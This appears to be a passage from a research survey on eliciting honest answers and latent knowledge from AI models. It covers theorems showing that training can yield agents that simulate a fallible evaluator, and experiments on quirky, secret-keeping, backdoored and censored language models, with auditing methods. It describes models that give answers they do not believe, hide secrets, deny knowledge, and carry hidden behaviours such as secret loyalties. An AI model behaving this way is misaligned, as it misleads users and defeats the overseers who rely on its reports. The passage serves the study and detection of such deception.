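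Rewarding true answers seems a reasonable way to get honest ones, and Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which true and honest answers coincide. Friedl and colleagues explain the conditions with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake he repeats it, so he is honest but wrong, and more skill would not help him. Another has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, because his model of the world is faulty. The theorem excludes the first failure by requiring that the agent's observations determine the answer with certainty, and the second by requiring a capable enough agent.

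Its proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. For almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent's causal model approaches the true one as the reward the agent loses through bad choices falls to zero. The true model gives the right answer a probability of one, so once the agent's estimate of that probability is off by less than one half, the agent must also rank that answer first. Its best guess is then always true, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

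The requirements are so demanding that even linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet them. The agent's answer must also affect the world only through the reward, which rules out any system whose answers people act on during training.

### Why perfect feedback does not settle the matter

The difficulty comes from questions outside the training set. Lemma 1 considers two rewards, U and Ũ, that have the same optimal policies in every situation in S but different ones elsewhere. An agent that is always optimal under Ũ is also optimal under U within S, so it is robustly capable by the developers' standard. If the training strategy may output any agent that meets this standard, it may output this one, which does very badly under U in some new situation.

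Friedl and colleagues apply this to an agent that judges whether computer code is correct. Let Y be whether the code is correct, D the agent's answer, and E the verdict of an engineer who evaluates the answers. The agent gets a reward of 1 if D equals E and 0 otherwise. The table gives three invented programs.

| Program | Y (truth) | E (engineer) | Honest agent | Agent that simulates the engineer |
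|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts every list correctly | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Crashes on every input | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Fails only on 29 February | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct |

If training uses only programs like the first two, the engineer is always right and both agents get full reward. The agents differ on the third program, which the engineer wrongly passes. Theorem 5.2 generalises this by comparing a reward U for the answer most likely to be true with a reward Ũ for agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes within S, the two rewards have the same best policies there. Their best policies differ outside S if the evaluator makes any mistake there, and by Lemma 1 the strategy may then produce the evaluation simulator, which is the same as the imitating answerer.

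Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the third program is in the training set with the engineer's label. Suppose the agent is 95% sure the program is faulty and 90% sure the engineer will pass it. Answering "correct" then has an expected reward of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for "incorrect", so the best policy is to give an answer the agent does not believe. A mistake like this is called learnable because the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

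Any agent that maximises the reward is certain to be dishonest if the data contains learnable mistakes, whereas with perfect data the theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible.

### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if it may output either of them "for all the developers know". It follows quickly that the developers cannot be certain of avoiding the simulator if nothing they know rules it out. The substantive part of the theorem is that even perfect feedback does not rule out the simulator, so better labels cannot end the indifference while the evaluator remains fallible somewhere.

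The abstract's broader wording, given in the first section, omits this condition. But real training algorithms, including gradient descent, favour some of the functions that fit their data over others. The theorem does not rule out that an algorithm could in principle favour honest agents every time. It means that the developers would have to know about this tendency and be able to prove it, and the description-length argument suggests that the usual tendency towards simple functions works against honesty.

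The theorem therefore implies that each of Christiano's three strategies must choose between the two answerers using something other than their answers on S. Shared structure and the consistency check use the number of bits that honesty requires, while direct extraction uses the activations and the computation that a reader performs. A penalty that rises equally for both answerers, or a check that both pass, does not help developers choose between them. Contrast-Consistent Search has this problem, since many probes satisfy its loss.

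Learnable mistakes are harder to escape because the honest agent gets less reward, so there is no tie to break. As the earlier count of bits showed, a strong enough prior can outweigh a limited number of these mistakes. But Theorem 5.1 describes an agent that maximises the reward exactly, as if the prior had no weight.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's causal model has the same variables as the true one, and that each question unambiguously names one of them. So the agent always has a variable for the diamond, or for whether the code is correct. They acknowledge that without this assumption it may be unclear what an honest answer is. The impossibility theorem holds even though the assumption makes the agent's task easier. But the encouraging Theorem 4.1 relies on the assumption, so it doesn't cover cases where the predictor represents particles and the developers ask about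 diamonds.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

An evaluation simulator would be useful if it simulated an evaluator who was always right. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tries to achieve this by adding to every training example a description of who or what is judging the answer, including the evaluator's faults. In use, the model receives a description of a better evaluator than any it met in training. The hope is that the model attributes the faults in its training data to the evaluators described there, and leaves them out when the description no longer mentions them.

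Harris and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts labelled by their slant, progressive or conservative, then tested it with the label "unbiased". A judging model rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The shuffled control shows that the extra text alone did not cause the gain. But the original model, given the same instruction, scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often. The labels limited the damage from the slanted texts but did not bring out anything the original model lacked. Because the judge and the model that wrote the training texts belong to the same family, Harris and colleagues treat the figures as only indicative.

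Their second experiment is closer to the problem of honest answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a simple addition problem with a user's answer and was asked whether it was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing. The label told the model how suggestible the evaluator was, in line with s. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and in the test the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The false-positive rate was 47.9% without labels and 21.6% with them, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages, and only six of the nine training runs learned to follow the label, while the other three kept agreeing with users.

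The test cases also differed little from the training cases. Whenever s was below 1, the truth already scored higher than agreement, so the training data contained many cases in which honest answers were labeled as the better ones. Nobody can supply such cases for questions that every available evaluator gets wrong.

Theorem 5.2 applies to this method too, with the description as one more input. The label "a perfect evaluator" lies outside S. Training on the labels in S could teach the model to answer either as the described evaluator would if it had the facts, or as people would expect that evaluator to answer. The labellers in the blackmail example are sure that nobody is blackmailing Alice, so they would expect a perfect evaluator to agree with them. Evaluation-conditioned training assumes that the pretrained model's prior favours the first interpretation. That assumption may be reasonable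 for a language model, since its training data includes a lot of text about experts correcting other people's mistakes, but it needs evidence of its own.

### Learnability and its limits

Suppose a compact honest reader exists and the objective prefers it. Training still has to find it. The standard definition of when this is possible is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability. Take a class of functions that answer yes or no. The class is PAC learnable if some algorithm succeeds for every target function f in the class, every distribution D of inputs, and every ε and η above zero. Success means that, given enough random examples (x, f(x)) with x drawn from D, the algorithm returns with probability at least 1 − η a function h for which

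P(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

The class is efficiently learnable if the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/η and the size of the problem.

The number of examples needed depends mainly on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a classical result that some method can predict f on a new input from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most the VC dimension divided by m. The linear probe with 4,097 parameters described earlier has a VC dimension of at most 4,097. If some setting of those parameters gives the right answer on every input, about 410,000 labelled examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below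 1%, and in practice far fewer are often enough.

The guarantee covers only new inputs from D. Suppose D contains only questions that labellers can answer, so that the honest and imitating answerers agree on every one. A learner that returns the imitating answerer then has an error rate of zero and satisfies the definition, even though that answerer may be wrong on every question the developers care about.

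Adding a few hard questions with correct labels may not help much. If they make up 0.1% of D, a reader with an error rate of 1% can get all of them wrong. The developers would have to demand an error rate well below 0.1%, and in the linear example the sample size that guarantees this is more than four million. If the hard questions have the labellers' wrong answers, the function that produced the labels is the imitating answerer, so a PAC guarantee means that training will find that answerer.

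Limited computation is a separate obstacle. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and on very few others. A defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. They prove that a defender can do this efficiently for any efficiently PAC learnable class of functions. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. It follows that this class is not efficiently learnable, although a learner with unlimited computation would need only a polynomial number of examples. So a developer cannot argue that training will find the honest reader merely because a small circuit computes it. The developer would have to rely on some special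 structure of the reader or the predictor, and nobody has identified a structure that is both provably sufficient and present in real networks.

The game also offers a limited way to test a reader without correct labels. The defender samples the function's own answers on other inputs, uses them to predict the answer to the input in question, and flags that input if the actual answer differs. This might catch a reader that was honest in general but lied about one topic. It would not catch the imitating answerer, because its answer about Alice follows the same rule as all its others. The defence also depends on the trigger being a random draw from the same distribution as the samples, and the questions that labellers cannot answer correctly are not a random draw.

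One result in the same paper is more encouraging for methods that look inside a model. For decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender can inspect the tree and decide whether an input has been altered in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once, which is faster than learning the function from examples. So examining how a function reaches its answer can be easier than learning what it computes. However, decision trees are much simpler than neural networks, and a developer has to recognise an honest translation rather than an altered input.

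### Why Christiano compared costs

These difficulties explain why Christiano relied so much on description length in 2021. He saw no way to argue about how hard it would be for training to find a shared part L. An argument from compression avoids that question because it works however messy the human model H is inside, as long as H correctly predicts how people use language.

We can show that an honest model has a description of a certain length by writing one down, without proving that the model stores words and people in a convenient form. If learning the honest answerer and the human model together is about as hard as learning each separately, a developer who can already learn each separately loses little competitiveness by insisting on honesty.

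The argument shows only whether the honest model scores better under the training objective. It assumes that training finds the model with the shortest description, or at least treats equally short models alike, and gradient descent may do neither. Christiano's main worry about the consistency check is that a network could learn H from brain scans before the check had any effect. That worry is about how training reaches a model step by step, which the argument doesn't cover because it compares only finished models.

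In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC lists the 2021 report among its earlier work and says it is no longer pursuing most of the approaches there. It turned to what it calls heuristic explanations, which resemble the accounts that interpretability researchers give of how a network produces its behaviour. Among the proposals described earlier, the closest to this work is the looser one, which examines why a reader's answers are consistent. ARC's agenda had changed again by the time of *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, and much of what it now considers central is absent from the earlier overview.

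## Testing a reader against known answers

Nobody can prove that a reader is honest, so developers have to test it on questions whose answers they know. The test is informative only if the labellers got some of the questions wrong and the developers have good evidence of what the predictor believes.

### What would count as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

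The beliefs that a reader extracts should mostly be true on subjects the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Developers can test this with settled facts, such as the capital of France. But on settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or widely believed by Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained for accuracy alone. The probes were right over 80% of the time on common facts. When the test included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

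A coherence test checks whether the extracted beliefs roughly follow the laws of logic and probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same answer. This test does not require known answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. As with Contrast-Consistent Search, a reader can pass this test by extracting a person's opinions instead of the model's own.

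**Uniformity** requires the same reader to work across subjects. Developers can test this by fitting the reader on statements about cities and applying it to statements about numbers. They depend on uniformity whenever they use a reader on questions that nobody can check. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against it, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction representing truth can differ even between statements about cities and their negations.

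The model should use the representation when it produces its output. We can test this by changing the representation and checking how the output changes. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella and a newspaper on a rainy day. Flipping its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" should make it choose worse. The test is harder to interpret in general, because nobody fully understands how a model gets from its beliefs to its text. For example, true beliefs would help both a model that informs people and one that deceives them, even though they would write different things.

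Whether the predictor uses a representation is also the standard most likely to separate an honest answerer from one that imitates the labeller, provided developers look at more than the answer. The predictor also uses its representation of the labeller's opinion, because it has to predict what the labeller will write. But changing that representation should mainly affect the predicted answer, whereas changing the predictor's own belief about the blackmail should also change its forecast of where Alice goes. This comparison is harder to make with a language model, because its only output is text.

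Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some areas as a by-product. This shows only that a model could have beliefs. They accept that current models may contain nothing that meets the four standards, in which case they think talking about the models' beliefs would not be very useful. They do not address a further doubt, raised by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller among others, about whether words can refer to anything for a system trained only on text.

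### Why overall accuracy misleads

In an invented test of 1,000 yes-no questions, the labeller gets 100 wrong. A reader that imitates the labeller perfectly scores 90% overall and 0% on those 100 disputed questions. An honest reader in the same test is attached to a predictor that is right on 828 of the other 900 questions and on 60 of the disputed ones.

| Reader | Right on the 900 | Right on the 100 disputed | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the labeller |
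|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitating | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Honest | 828 | 60 | 88.8% | 86.8% |
| Guessing | 450 | 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The imitating reader has the highest overall accuracy, and its lead grows if developers score the test against the labeller's own answers. The honest reader's advantage appears only on the disputed questions, so developers should report accuracy on those questions separately.

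The honest reader scored 60%, which is the most an honest reader can score here, because the predictor is wrong about the other 40 disputed questions. With only 100 questions, someone guessing would get 60 or more right about 3% of the time.

In practice, developers do not have correct answers to the questions their best labellers get wrong. Researchers therefore simulate this situation using questions with known answers. They train a model to get some of them wrong and withhold the correct answers to those questions from whoever fits the reader.

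### Quirky models: Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built an early test of this kind. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when Bob's name appears with an addition problem, the model should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should call 241 + 132 = 473 true and 241 + 132 = 373 false.

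The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only. On these prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Bob's prompts show which one it learned. Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses:

- **Context-dependent knowledge:** the model represents a person's view only when that person is in the prompt. A probe could then not recover the truth from Bob's prompts.
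- **Context-independent knowledge:** the model represents each person's view in every context.
- **The "chameleon" hypothesis:** the model represents only the truth, or the view of some typical person, in every context, and adjusts its output to fit the prompt.

They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, a measure called AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probe recovered:

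(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

A harder test used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. Hard questions included arithmetic with larger numbers and facts about smaller cities. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap based on unrounded scores. Most of the difficulty measures only modestly predicted how well the models did, and they are weak evidence of which questions people find hard.

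Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers switched to Bob's answers. A developer therefore has to choose a layer, and has to do so without using Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues tested the probes on questions like those in their training and chose the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's.

Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap on the harder test. When the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%, so its ability to learn without labels did not help. It was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, its result fell from 67% to about zero when the prompts came in many styles, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. In its favour, Contrast-Consistent Search rarely learned to follow the model's output instead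 of the truth.

The researchers also tried to detect when the model's answer was unreliable without working out the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on new questions departed from that pattern. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, although it had seen no examples from Bob.

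These results count against the first hypothesis, at least for the middle layers of these models. They do not show that the probes found the model's own view, since Alice is always right and a probe for "what Alice would say" would get the same score. The test also needs prompts that the model answers truthfully, to train the probe on. The imitating answerer is a process that does not track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions people cannot check, and Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always use a process of this kind.

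Fabien Roger and colleagues published benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering in the same year. They trained models on proxies for an outcome, much as a developer might train a predictor on readings from the vault's sensors. They fitted readers only on examples where the proxies were right, then tested whether the readers could predict the outcome when the proxies were wrong. Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody trained the correct answers into these models. A reader may therefore fail because the model never learned the outcome.

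### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained the secret-keeping models used in the activation oracle tests described earlier. Besides the models with a secret word and those with encoded instructions, they trained a third family of models that give advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that they know the user's gender. In each test, a smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from a conversation and whatever information an extraction method supplied.

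When the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly, the best methods did not use activations. One began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Another had the model complete the user's next message. With either method, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on encoded instructions and on gender, where guessing would be right half the time. No method worked well on the secret word.

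Methods that read activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. These methods did worse on direct questions about the secret than on ordinary requests that the model needed the secret to answer well. The researchers think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without first representing the secret. A reader may therefore miss a fact that the model knows but is not using at that moment.

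Activation oracles later did better than these methods. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could help an auditor identify what fine-tuning had changed. They trained models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. The auditor scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the training. An earlier method that reads activations did equally well, and methods that didn't use activations did slightly worse. It is unclear whether a higher score was possible, since most of the models behaved normally on other subjects.

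### Answers that come from the reader

A correct answer is evidence about the predictor only if the reader could not have gotten it from another source. A decoder built from a language model could also draw on the text that produced the activations, which it may be able to reconstruct, or on what it learned in its own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities with LatentQA decoders and with Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into a model without additional training. They asked questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. As a control, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations.

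| Target and reader | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Activations gave no overall advantage. The LatentQA decoder's large lead over linear probes on such questions, described earlier, is therefore weak evidence that the decoder reads the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This worked about as well as the decoder on most question types.

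To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, the researchers taught target models facts about invented people. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes matched what the name would suggest. The decoder for Llama named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text alone. When the facts were shuffled among the people before the target was trained, the decoder's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from names. In a third version, the countries, foods and other attributes were also invented, and the decoder scored zero on all of them.

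In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the decoder on facts about invented people and attached it to a target that had never learned them. A decoder that reported only information stored in the target would have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but none can have come from the target.

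A decoder with broader training can do better, as the activation oracles did in a similar test with invented people. The facts may also be hard to extract by any method. Where Li and colleagues had enough data to train a linear probe on the target's activations, the probe was right only 18–38% of the time.

These findings suggest how a reader could come to imitate the labellers even if the predictor had never computed their answer. The reader could extract from the activations that a woman is running errands, then use its own knowledge of the world to infer that nobody is blackmailing her.

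### Controls and interventions

Developers can compare a reader with several controls:

- **Text only.** Give a second reader the input text and the question, without activations. Only the first reader's advantage over this one counts as evidence that it reads the predictor.
- **A model without the knowledge.** Apply the same method to the model as it was before fine-tuning. When Cywiński and colleagues did this, the extracted information gave the auditor no benefit and sometimes misled it. The exception was a small benefit for encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.
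- **Random probes.** Mallen and colleagues generated probes with random weights and used labels only to decide which side meant "true". Some of them separated true from false statements reasonably well, so beating 50% is not enough.
- **Shuffled activations.** Ask the question about one input but supply the activations from another. If the reader still gives the right answer for the first input, the answer did not come from the activations.
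- **Disagreement.** Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the predictor and the reader's own model would give different answers. If adding the predictor's activations changes the reader's answer to match the predictor's, the reader is probably using them.

A reader can pass all of these and still report information that the predictor does not use. To check this, developers have to change the supposed belief and watch the predictor's behaviour. Mallen and colleagues did so by replacing an activation h with

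h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w,

where μ is the average activation and w is the direction found by the probe, scaled to length one. The angle brackets measure how far h lies from the average in that direction. If h is three units on the "true" side, h′ is three units on the "false" side and otherwise unchanged.

The effect depended strongly on how they found w. Reversing the difference between the average activations for true and false statements changed the models' answers much more than reversing the direction found by logistic regression, even though logistic regression recovered slightly more of the gap between Alice and Bob. The effects were also fairly small in the middle layers, where this kind of probe transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that altered activations may cause errors that build up through the later layers, which would make the test less reliable.

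Developers should also compare an intervention with random changes of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. Zhu and colleagues used this control in the barista stories.

### How far planted knowledge resembles learned knowledge

Fine-tuning can make planted knowledge unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made methods that read them unrealistically effective on the secret word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. The models still learned each secret in a single round of fine-tuning, however, and the researchers expect that secrets that emerge from longer and more varied training may be spread more widely across the activations.

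*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that a method's score on planted knowledge depends partly on how the researchers planted it. The team built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing harder still. Quirky models show a smaller effect of the same kind. When their creators updated all of a model's parameters instead of training a small add-on, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered fell from 76% to 69%.

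*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models with secrets planted for the experiment. The models often make false claims about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. The main tests used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with 90 questions and over 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model and checked by another.

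Three methods were the most effective at getting true answers. One presented the question as ordinary text for the model to continue, without the usual chat format. Another put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and the third fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73% after it, although the training data did not mention the censored subjects. Some of the methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship, since unrelated conversations in the prompt and fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful. No method removed all the false answers.

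Having the model complete the user's message was among the best methods Cywiński and colleagues found for extracting planted secrets, but it made both censored models less honest. How well a method works on planted secrets is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will work on knowledge that a model acquired and learned to suppress in its normal training.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect false answers. In one, they showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was correct. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. They also trained linear probes on pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to give false information. The probes were less accurate than the questioning method on the larger model and about as accurate on the smaller one. Probes take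 less compute to run, but here too a developer could learn most of what they revealed by questioning the model in this way.

Censored facts are still easier to test than the knowledge that Christiano was concerned about. The models learned these facts from human-written text, then learned to withhold them on a recognisable set of subjects. In the blackmail example, no labeller knows the correct answer and nothing about the question marks it as unusual. As a closer test, Mallen and colleagues propose training a model on ordinary human feedback that contains mistakes, with no sign in the prompt of which labels are reliable, and then checking whether a reader can tell when the model is repeating one of those mistakes.
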